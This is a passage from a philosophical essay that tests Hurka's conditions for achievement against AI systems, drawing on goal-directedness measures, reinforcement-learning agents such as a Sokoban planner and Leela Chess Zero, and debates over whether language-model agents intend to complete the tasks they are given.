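The definition also handles a case of deviant causation. On his way to kill his uncle, Louis becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, so running the pedestrian over had lower expected utility for him than not doing so. Under the definition, he therefore did not intend it.

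But the results depend on which variables we use to describe the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where it will hit a man, and the collision will save five people further on. She intends to hit him but not to kill him if the collision and his death are separate variables, but she intends his death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who studies both to get good grades and to get a job that depends on them, and who would study for either alone. By their definition she does not intend to get the job, because once good grades are certain, the job follows and she has no reason left to study. If we add a variable for her satisfaction with her grades, she does intend to get the job. On Hurka's simplest measure, achieving both as goals would be worth 1 + 2 = 3 units and achieving only the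 grades as a goal would be worth 1, so the choice of variables can triple the value.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket *intends* to win five million dollars, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient when the chance is only 30%. They prefer "hopes." Hurka can't accept this as a rule about intention, because his sprinter intends to win with the same 30% chance. He also doesn't need it, since the minimum chance of success he requires already excludes the lottery case. An older definition by Cohen and Levesque would be a bigger problem for him. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarize it, the agent must have a plan that she justifiably believes will bring about the outcome. This definition captures commitment over time, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's leaves out, but it implies that the sprinter doesn't intend to win, because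 the sprinter has no such belief.

The evidence for definitions like these comes mainly from people's judgments about stories. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that more people thought it permissible to divert the trolley when doing so would save more lives, or when the one person saved would be the agent's brother. This supports the idea that people consider an agent's utilities when they judge what she may do. It is less direct evidence about how people recognize intentions, and it doesn't show whether any machine has them.

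To apply the definition to a trained network, we would need to know its probabilities and utilities, which are exactly what is in dispute. *The Reasons that Agents Act* addresses this by assuming that the system's behaviour is robustly optimal. If that holds, we can infer the system's beliefs and preferences from its behaviour. This is a strong assumption, and the CoinRun agent did not meet it, since it did well only until the researchers moved the coin.

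### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

They first imagine a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching, and they say the definition would count any agent as directed at whatever it cannot affect. Every mouse in that maze has a MEG score of 0, as they acknowledge in a note, so the case does not refute MEG. We can read a score of 0 as a lack of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest for low scores in general. But the case is a problem for anyone who wants to use MEG to find competent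 pursuit in Hurka's sense. If the compound that Bradford's chemist is trying to create is impossible, nothing she does affects whether she makes it, so she scores 0 even though Hurka would call her competent. One remedy is to calculate the score in the world as the agent believes it to be, but we would then need to know its beliefs.

Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is better. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win in under an hour may play in exactly the same way. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or something to eat. Experiments can partly answer this argument. Langosco and colleagues separated two such goals by moving the coin, and similar experiments would separate many finer ones. No finite number of experiments could rule out every alternative, but the same is true of people, and we don't conclude that tennis players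 have no goals. Still, because alternatives remain, a score for one candidate goal can't by itself support a claim about precisely what the system achieved, and precision is one of the things Hurka values.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze, where they watch and respond to each other. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use cannot represent this mutual influence, and the game-theoretic methods that do represent it become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits what researchers can measure in systems that negotiate with people or with one another. But Rajcic and Søgaard say that the lack of a measurement is not evidence that such systems lack goals.

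The most promising reply to the whole critique is to look inside the system as well as at its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues hope to do this by applying MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. Rajcic and Søgaard describe another attempt, in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even one system, may realize the same goal in many ways, so there may be no common pattern to find. They also think that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that learns to look for cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow.

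Rajcic and Søgaard support the first of these objections with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Because the classifiers did no better than chance, they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. This is weak evidence. A network that sorts points into two groups has a function, but few people would say that it has a goal. The weights also determine how each network sorts any point, so if the two tasks need different answers, someone could tell the networks apart by running them on a few well-chosen points, and the experiment shows only that one way of reading weights did not work.

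An internal interpretation can also be too easy to find. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, treat a machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem where it cannot observe everything that matters (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they ignore how the machine came about. On their account, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal states influence the hidden world through "actions" that exist only in the interpretation. Finding that internal states *can* be read as beliefs and goals is therefore not enough. Researchers would also have to change the states they take to represent a goal and see whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly.

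Rajcic and Søgaard cite animal research that may count more heavily against the stronger reading of Hurka's first condition. El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice can track their progress through a task's structure without explicitly representing the goal. If that is enough for a mouse to pursue a goal, then failing to find a represented goal in an AI system does not show that the system pursues none, though it would be evidence that the system has not settled on a goal and planned from it. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, but they are open to using the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. This is compatible with List's view that predictive success is evidence of agency rather than agency itself.

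### Matching the measures to Hurka's conditions

None of the measures needs to test for success, because once we know the goal we can see whether it came about. They differ in how much they can reveal about Hurka's other requirements.

| Measure | Behaviour directed at a goal | Means chosen for their effects | Goal represented | One goal kept over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Tests it, by degree | Does not test it | Only if applied to internal states | Partly, since one utility function must predict every decision |
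| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Tests it against a rule | Does not test it | Does not test it | Partly, by allowing for changes of goal |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Tests it, yes or no | Tests it | Does not test it | Partly, by grouping decisions that serve the same end |
| Intended outcomes (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Takes beliefs and preferences as given | Assumes it | Assumes it | Does not test it |

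MEG is best suited to the weaker reading of Hurka's first condition, since it measures whether behaviour is directed at an outcome. It also tests part of competence, because a system gets the maximum score if it always takes the uniquely best action, which is the best available means in Hurka's sense. But MEG does not require his minimum chance of success. If the only options are to buy a lottery ticket or not, someone who always buys one scores a full bit for the goal of winning, however bad the odds, because rescaling the utilities does not change the score.

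The test of adaptation comes closest to Hurka's requirement that an agent choose a means *because* of its chance of realizing the goal. An agent that meets this requirement would choose differently if the chance changed, but the thermostat would not. The test can also show which of a system's goals are means to others, so it could support the kind of count that relative generality requires. But a system can adapt without representing its goal or having settled on it, so passing the test would not be enough on the stronger reading.

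Hurka's requirement that one goal last through a project is harder to test. Orseau and colleagues come closest to testing it, with a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. When they assumed a single goal throughout, treating the triangle as a device explained its path better than treating it as an agent. When they allowed the goal to change, treating it as an agent explained the path far better. Researchers could compare the same two assumptions for a system that works on a long task. Even if a single goal fitted every step, they would not know whether the system had kept that goal or been given it again each time, as a thermostat is given its setting.

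No measure here tests Hurka's last requirement, that the agent have a true and justified assumption about how her means will lead to her goal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of causation that bears on whether competence helps explain success. Roughly, an action causes a result if, with suitable facts held fixed, the result would not have happened without it. Hurka's archer passes this test if we hold both gusts of wind fixed, even though she was wrong about the arrow's path. To find such a mistake in a machine, researchers would need to know what it expects to happen between its action and the result.

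## Do reinforcement-learning agents choose means for the sake of ends?

Hurka's competence condition requires an agent to choose a means *because* of its chance of success, so we need to know how a system selects its actions as well as what it does. Reinforcement-learning agents are good test cases because engineers know how the agents were trained, and researchers have worked out much of what happens inside a few of them.

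### Learning what pays off later

Reinforcement learning provides the learning history that Butlin requires for a goal, but supervised learning, such as AlexNet's, which supplies the correct answer to every training example, does not. To do well over a whole video game, a system has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can earn more reward later, even if they earn none now.

Butlin counts a system as an agent only if its learning was sensitive to the instrumental value of its actions, which comes from the situations they lead to. He therefore excludes systems that only learn which of several slot machines pays best. Their choices earn different rewards but don't change what they face next, so they can't learn to choose an action as a means to a later reward.

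DQN, the Atari program, learned its estimates of future reward by a method called Q-learning. Write $Q(s,a)$ for its estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward $r$ it received plus the value of the best action in the new situation $s'$:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Suppose an agent starts in a hall. The side door gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. The corridor gives no reward but leads to a kitchen, where opening a cupboard gives a reward of 1. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. The estimate for the side door has already settled at 0.3, and the others start at 0. The agent sometimes explores, so it occasionally takes the corridor.

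| Trips down the corridor | Estimate for opening the cupboard | Estimate for taking the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Many | 1 | 0.9 |

On the second trip, for example, the estimate for the corridor becomes $0+0.5\,(0+0.9\times0.5-0)=0.225$. After the third trip it is higher than the estimate for the side door, and the agent prefers the corridor from then on. The agent came to prefer the corridor because it led to the cupboard, although it received no reward for walking down the corridor itself.

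Choosing actions by their learned values looks very much like taking a means to an end. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada says that the reward function fixes what the agent seeks for its own sake, and that the values it learns predict how much future reward each action will bring. Games provide an even better argument. If a win earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, the expected total reward after a move is the probability of winning. A program that plays the move with the highest stored value therefore plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. Hurka compares means in the same way, by their chance of achieving the end.

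### What a stored value leaves out

However, a stored value doesn't include what the reward is for or how the agent will get it. The hall agent's estimate of 0.9 for the corridor could equally stand for a cupboard two steps away or a 90% chance of a reward of 1 at the next step. The agent has no record that the corridor leads to the kitchen. It is quite like the person in Hurka's example who knows what she is doing at each of three steps but has no idea that they will lead to her goal, and who does not pursue that goal competently.

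On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent also depends on its history. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's choices. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because it did not learn from the consequences of its own outputs. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a human being that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

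For Hurka, a system's history seems to be the wrong thing to look at. If the copy had the same parameters as the original, the two would select every action in the same way, so either both would choose moves because of their chance of success or neither would. The reverse problem arises with a chess program whose programmers wrote both its rules and its method of evaluating positions. Butlin would say it is not an agent because it has learned nothing, yet it picks each move because of where the move leads.

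Butlin replies that theories based only on immediate causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. That is a problem only if we already know that DQN has a goal in the relevant sense. Hurka could say that neither system has one.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, makes a better argument for the importance of learning, based on control. He claims that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its actions, and that it acquires this mechanism by learning. In his example, a simple program defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program learns from rewards which way to go. Räz says the program contains no representation of reasons or intentions, so he attributes only a thin kind of agency to it. His argument bears more on whether a success belongs to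 the program or to its designers than on whether the program intended it.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, compare reinforcement learning with human practice and conclude that it can give a system abilities of a new, "blended" kind. But they describe practice as *intentionally* trying out a rough version of an ability and adjusting it in light of feedback. If practice requires intention, we can't infer that a system has intentions just because its training resembles practice, since we would first have to show that the system was practising.

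### Habit and goal-directed control

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* scores systems on five dimensions instead of dividing them into agents and non-agents. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, power to affect the world without help, planning, and the ability to act for reasons. A bacterium that avoids harmful chemicals scores low on goal-directedness, rather than zero, because attributing goals to it helps us predict its behavior.

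A high score requires goal-directed control, in which the system separately represents how valuable the possible outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then combines the two to work out the value of each action. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, in which the system learns the value of each action directly. The hall agent uses habitual control.

Dung's profile doesn't always fit Hurka's conditions. Following Butlin, Dung gives some credit for planning to any system with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. That would include the hall agent, even though it never considers the kitchen before it sets off. His standard for acting for reasons is much higher. He suggests that it is sufficient to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and revise or endorse them, but he leaves open whether this is necessary. If it is, few animals act intentionally, whereas Hurka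 seems to allow that many do. Goal-directed control lies between these two standards and is close to what Hurka requires for competence.

Psychologists test for goal-directed control in animals by changing the value of an outcome. Dung cites the outcome-devaluation experiments of Adams and Dickinson (1981), and Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later made such tests part of their account of goal-directed action. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then take the lever away and put the rat off the food, for instance by making it ill after it eats. When they return the lever, they deliver no food, so the rat can't learn anything new by pressing. The rat was pressing for the food if it now presses less than before, and out of habit if it presses just as much.

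We can run the same test on the hall agent by putting it directly in the kitchen, reducing the cupboard's reward to 0, and letting it open the cupboard until its estimate for doing so is almost 0. When we return it to the hall, its estimate for the corridor is still 0.9, so it walks to the worthless cupboard. If it is still learning, the corridor estimate falls to about 0.45 after that trip and 0.225 after another, and it takes the side door only after the second trip. If its parameters are frozen, it takes the corridor every time.

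The agent could also have a model, meaning a record of where each action leads and what reward it finds there. Butlin's example is an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps these records in two tables. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best one. When an agent like this returns to the hall, it calculates that the corridor is now worth $0.9\times0=0$ and the side door 0.3. It therefore takes the side door, passing the test without ever having walked down the corridor to a worthless cupboard.

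A change in the value of an outcome can matter in board games too. Suppose a chess player needs only a draw to win a tournament. One move leads to a certain draw, and another wins 60% of the time and loses 40% of the time. If a win normally counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the stored values are 0.5 for the safe move and 0.6 for the risky one, so a program that uses them takes the risk. A program that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately can count a draw as 1 and choose the safe move. It can do this without looking ahead, because it keeps its estimate of what will happen separate from how much each result is worth.

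### Choosing a move by search

Programs like AlphaGo do look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. One part of its network, the policy head, suggests moves to consider. Another, the value head, predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if the policy head favours it or if the value head predicts good results from the positions that follow, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

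An engine that searches in this way comes close to choosing a move "because" of where it leads, in Hurka's sense. If the positions after a move start to look worse, the search visits that move less often, and the engine may choose another. The line of play it predicts is also something like the assumption Hurka requires about how the means will lead to the goal. The match is not exact, since the number of visits depends partly on the policy head's move probabilities, but a long search reduces their influence.

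In a later paper, Butlin makes the stronger claim that agents which choose actions with a learned model act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung objects that choosing actions this way shows only goal-directed control. The human brain also calculates the results of possible movements when it controls our muscles, and we can't reflect on those calculations. If calculation were enough, such processes would count as intentional action.

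His objection is convincing for people, whose motor calculations are a small part of a mind with its own goals. It is weaker for a chess engine, because the search selects everything the engine does and doesn't serve a larger agent. And Hurka doesn't require the reflection that Dung thinks is missing.

### Planning in networks without a planner

Many reinforcement-learning agents have no built-in search procedure, but some may learn one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network passes each board through its layers three times before it moves. Researchers call it "model-free" because its designers gave it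 no model of the game, but the label doesn't describe what the network learned. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has no standard mathematical model of an agent and struggles to define "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. From the activations at one square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Its predictions were far more accurate than those of a probe given only the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the first probe's predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes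 to targets.

The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the agent started on an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, its predicted routes matched its later moves more closely. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is less conclusive than the rest because it comes mainly from individual examples.

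To show that the routes affect behaviour, the researchers made levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's own patterns to the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take and the long route as its next step. An attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. The table compares the success rates with those for random patterns of the same size.

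| Route changed | Patterns added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, and their results varied a lot, so the first-layer comparison for a box's path is fairly weak evidence. The third-layer comparison is much stronger.

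Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of the same design stores its plans in particular channels, which are grids of activations with one number for each square. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board, its solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 channels that did not seem to hold plans reduced the solve rate by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

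The researchers also found weights that extend a route by one square in the direction of a push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to develop. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately.

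The Sokoban agent therefore pushes a box to the right partly *because* that push is on a route to a target, and it gives up the route when a wall blocks it. This is what Anscombe's test requires of someone who does one thing in order that another will happen. The agent would probably fail a devaluation test, though, because it has no input that could indicate that a box on a target no longer earns a reward. If its parameters were frozen, it would go on planning routes to targets, as it was trained to do.

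### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Leela's policy network, which picks chess moves without search, also learned to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, showed that a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that how it does so varies a lot between positions.

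Sandmann and colleagues' results make it harder to say that the network chooses its moves because of what it finds when it looks ahead. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles with one clearly winning move, it would have played that move if stopped at an intermediate layer, but it played another after the final layer. In these puzzles, which they call *forgotten*, the network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. The look-ahead still worked, since they could read the later moves of the winning line from the network's activations, and interfering with those activations made the winning move less likely.

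In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value head predicted a better result after the winning move than after the move the network chose. A preference for safe play overrides the winning move in the network's late layers. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles.

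One could blame the network's training for its mistakes on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search that produces the network's training targets on those puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and a preference for safe moves presumably helps in most ordinary games.

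In the forgotten puzzles, the network chooses a move because it resembles moves that usually work, even though it has evidence that another is better. On Hurka's view, that choice is incompetent. The network may still choose other moves because of their chance of winning, since it solves 88.6% of a more general set of puzzles and its look-ahead clearly influences its choice in many positions. It may therefore meet the competence condition on some moves and not on others. The full engine solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time to search.

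### How deep do the goals go?

Hurka gives more value to an achievement when more goals serve it, so it matters whether these agents have subgoals or only rank possible next moves. The Sokoban network has some subgoals, since its channels represent pushes that it won't make for many steps. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the second box's push in a separate long-term channel until the first box has passed.

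Suppose the agent solves a level by pushing each of its four boxes five times. If the 20 pushes were separate goals, they would be worth 20 on Hurka's simplest measure. If each set of five pushes serves the goal of getting a box to its target, each of those four goals adds 6, and the total is 44. If the four box goals also serve the goal of solving the puzzle, that goal adds 25, and the total is 69. These figures ignore that earlier pushes make later ones possible. The experiments support 44 better than 69, because researchers have found routes for boxes inside the network, and the agent sometimes changes which box goes to which target, but they have not identified a representation of the solved puzzle. The pushes are also very similar, which for Hurka makes the achievement less difficult.

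A Go or chess engine that searches has a different structure. It evaluates every move by its chance of winning. If it wins after playing 100 moves, and each served the goal of winning, Hurka's measure gives $100+101=201$. A human player who made the same 100 moves in pursuit of ten plans, such as securing a corner, with ten moves serving each plan, would score $100+110+111=321$. We may find it useful to say that an engine wants to capture the queen, as Dung notes, but its search represents positions and predicted results, not capturing the queen as a goal. The line it expects may include a capture, and it may play its first move to make that capture possible, but on the next turn it searches again and may expect a different line.

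### Which agents pass?

| Agent | Weaker reading: behaviour directed at a goal | Competence: means chosen for their chance of success | Stronger reading: goal represented, settled on and planned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values (the hall agent, DQN) | Yes | Doubtful, since it has no record of what its actions lead to | No |
| Learned planner (the Sokoban network) | Yes | Yes, for pushes along a route | Probably, for getting a box to a target |
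| Leela's policy network without search | Yes | In many positions, but not in forgotten puzzles | Not shown |
| Engine with search (Leela, AlphaGo) | Yes | Yes, if it searches for long enough | In part, since it represents and plans but does not settle on a goal |

The entries in the first column depend on how little the weaker reading requires. The hall agent reliably reaches the cupboard from any starting point, and if someone moves the agent away, it goes back. That may be enough for active pursuit, though not for achievement without competence.

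The Sokoban network fits the stronger reading better than AlphaGo does, although AlphaGo plays a much harder game. The network's plans resemble Bratman's intentions. It keeps them from one move to the next and can revise them. Conflicting routes compete until the strongest suppresses the others, much as an intention to fly to Lisbon on Friday rules out dinner at home that evening. An engine that searches again on every turn settles on only one move at a time. It never settles on winning either, because its engineers gave it no other end that could conflict with winning or lead it to give up that end.

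## Do language models given a task intend to complete it?

Training gave the Sokoban network one goal, and it would keep pushing boxes onto targets whatever anyone told it. A language-model agent receives each task as text, so it can switch from porting a program to planning a party with the same parameters. If the agent intends to finish the port, its intention must depend on something that appears after the user makes the request, such as the text in the model's context or the files that the scaffold keeps. Philosophers who disagree about whether these systems have intentions are often talking about different parts of them.

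### Plans written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute beliefs and desires to the whole agent, which includes the model, the scaffold and its files. They accept that a language model on its own can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. But in an agent like the Smallville characters, they identify a belief with a sentence in the memory file, and a desire with a sentence there that describes what the character wants. That sentence counts as a desire because it influences the character's plans and, through them, its actions.

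Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this proposal against the main theories of belief and desire. According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character who invited the whole town to a party seems to have had such a disposition. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs and desires must be internal states that have content, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalizations of everyday psychology. Sentences in a file can meet all three conditions. Fodor also held that we think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language is English.

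Some theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an unconscious agent has no desires. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology finds for them in humans, may also object, since these agents work so differently from us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to the objection about consciousness that if intelligent aliens landed, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

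Their argument is about belief and desire, but it comes close to covering intention too. On Davidson's early theory, an agent acts intentionally if a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause the action in the right way. The Smallville scaffold also saves each plan and lets the character revise it, which meets some of Bratman's conditions for intention. The causal link is the weak point, because a sentence in a file affects an action only through a very large neural network, which may be responding to something else. Similarly, a smoker may read "I will give up" in her diary every morning without the sentence having any influence on her.

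Other philosophers attribute attitudes to the model itself. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses cases in which a model's text refers to something new, and argues that this behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing how engineers implemented it. Anyone who follows Dennett here would take that as direct evidence that the model has them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also requires the model to have robust dispositions to act. A chatbot that expresses a wish to see Paris will often express a wish to see Rome if someone rephrases the question, and it can't travel to either. The porting agent does act, so we can test how robust its dispositions are.

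### The actor and the part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that we should not take attributions of intention to language models literally. They are discussing base models, which have learned only to continue text. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant and then gives a user's question, the most likely continuation is a helpful assistant's answer. If it describes a jealous lover, the same model will produce jealous text. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that samples words from it, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but they say the simulator has none, not even simulated ones. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) presents a similar idea, in which the text so far constrains what its hypothetical author would believe,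 desire and intend.

Their best example is the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model doesn't choose an object at the start and stick to it, as a person would. It only makes each answer fit the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

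An agent on a long job might likewise take, at each point, the sort of step that someone with a plan would take next, without having settled on any plan. If we ran it again from halfway, it might organize the rest of the work quite differently. On Bratman's theory, such an agent would not have intended to do the later parts of the job the way it eventually did them.

However, Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the chatbot could easily fix the problem by writing its object down where the user can't see it, so that its later answers depend on the note. The porting agent does something similar when it lists the program's modules in a file and decides on their order. Two runs continued from that point would both read the list and probably go on to the same module. In that case the agent has made a decision, even if only the file records it. People rely on such records too. If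 a traveller has to check her calendar to remember which train she chose, we would still say she had decided to take it.

The comparison with acting is also limited. An actor has her own intentions, such as giving a good performance, which explain why she speaks her character's lines. On Shanahan and colleagues' view, nothing like this lies behind the model's characters. Some actions on stage are also real, and an actor who cooks an omelette while playing a chef intends to cook it, whatever her character wants. The Rust program that an agent produces is real too, and whether it compiles doesn't depend on whether the agent was playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a system can affect the world, for instance by sending email, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot.

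They are surely right as far as safety is concerned, but the perfectionist still needs to know whether anything has the goal. If the simulator has no goals, the best candidate is the character, a pattern of behaviour that lasts as long as the text supporting it. Developers have also changed the models since then. When they reward a model for completing tasks over many episodes, a readiness to complete whatever task it receives may become part of its parameters rather than one role among many.

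### Can a system that means nothing intend anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions that the model can't have. They begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what she said was still false, because her intention to refer to the animal determines what "bat" refers to, despite her listeners' reasonable interpretation. They then extend the point to all words.

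Their other premise is that language models lack the necessary attitudes. Their reasons are that the models learn from text alone, and so have no information about the things words refer to, and that the models process information in the wrong way.

If that argument is right, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a problem, because a sentence in a file can be a desire for a party only if it is about a party. The sentence a user typed would still be about a party, because she meant something by it, but the plans the model wrote for itself would not be about anything.

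The conclusion matters less for achievement than it first appears. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mostly discuss intentions to communicate, and Hurka allows that animals can intentionally affect their surroundings without saying anything. Someone could therefore lack every intention about what "bat" refers to and still intend to get something out of a window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from training on text is broader, but it is weaker for the porting agent than for a chatbot discussing bats. The agent works on files, compilers and tests. It can open a file it names, change it, and receive an error message that depends on the change, whereas the chatbot has no such causal contact with bats. The party organizer is in between, since it knows the retiring colleague only through messages.

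Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, calls it a category mistake to attribute autonomous goal pursuit to language models. Undertaking a commitment, in his sense, means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you, hold you to what you said and make you bear the consequences. He holds that no behavioural evidence could show that a system has such a place and that greater capability would not give it one, though he leaves open whether future institutions might.

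Commitment of this kind is a social status, like owing money, whereas Bratman's commitments are psychological. A woman who secretly decides to learn the piano is committed in his sense, because the decision ends her deliberation and leads her to look for a teacher, but nobody else can hold her to it. Hurka's account requires at most a psychological commitment. So Fenoglio could be right about who is accountable for a language model's work without having shown that the model has no intentions.

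Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They call a system an "agentic tool" if it can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. The term does not presuppose human-like intentions. They also warn that fluent language leads us to attribute a mind to the system, much as we see faces in clouds. An agentic tool might satisfy the weaker reading of Hurka's first condition but not the stronger one. Calling a system an agentic tool is a sensible default. Whether a particular agent is more than that depends on how the goals and plans in its text affect what it does, which researchers have begun to measure.

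### Does the written reasoning steer the action?

Many current models write out reasoning before they act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can run. The model had to cross a 9 × 9 grid of text characters, pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the current grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. It then wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

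To find out when the model settled on a move, the researchers cut off its reasoning at many points and forced an immediate choice. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it would eventually make, and over the last quarter it gave 0.92. The move it rated most probable changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning, and the rest of the reasoning didn't change it. In 753 decisions the text clearly stated a move at some point, and in nearly all of them the forced choice had already settled by then, typically 523 tokens earlier.

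That could suggest that the text comments on a decision made elsewhere in the network. But the decision changed when the researchers inserted one sentence into the text asserting that the model's second-ranked move was correct, and then forced a choice.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | How often the inserted sentence switched the choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
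| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

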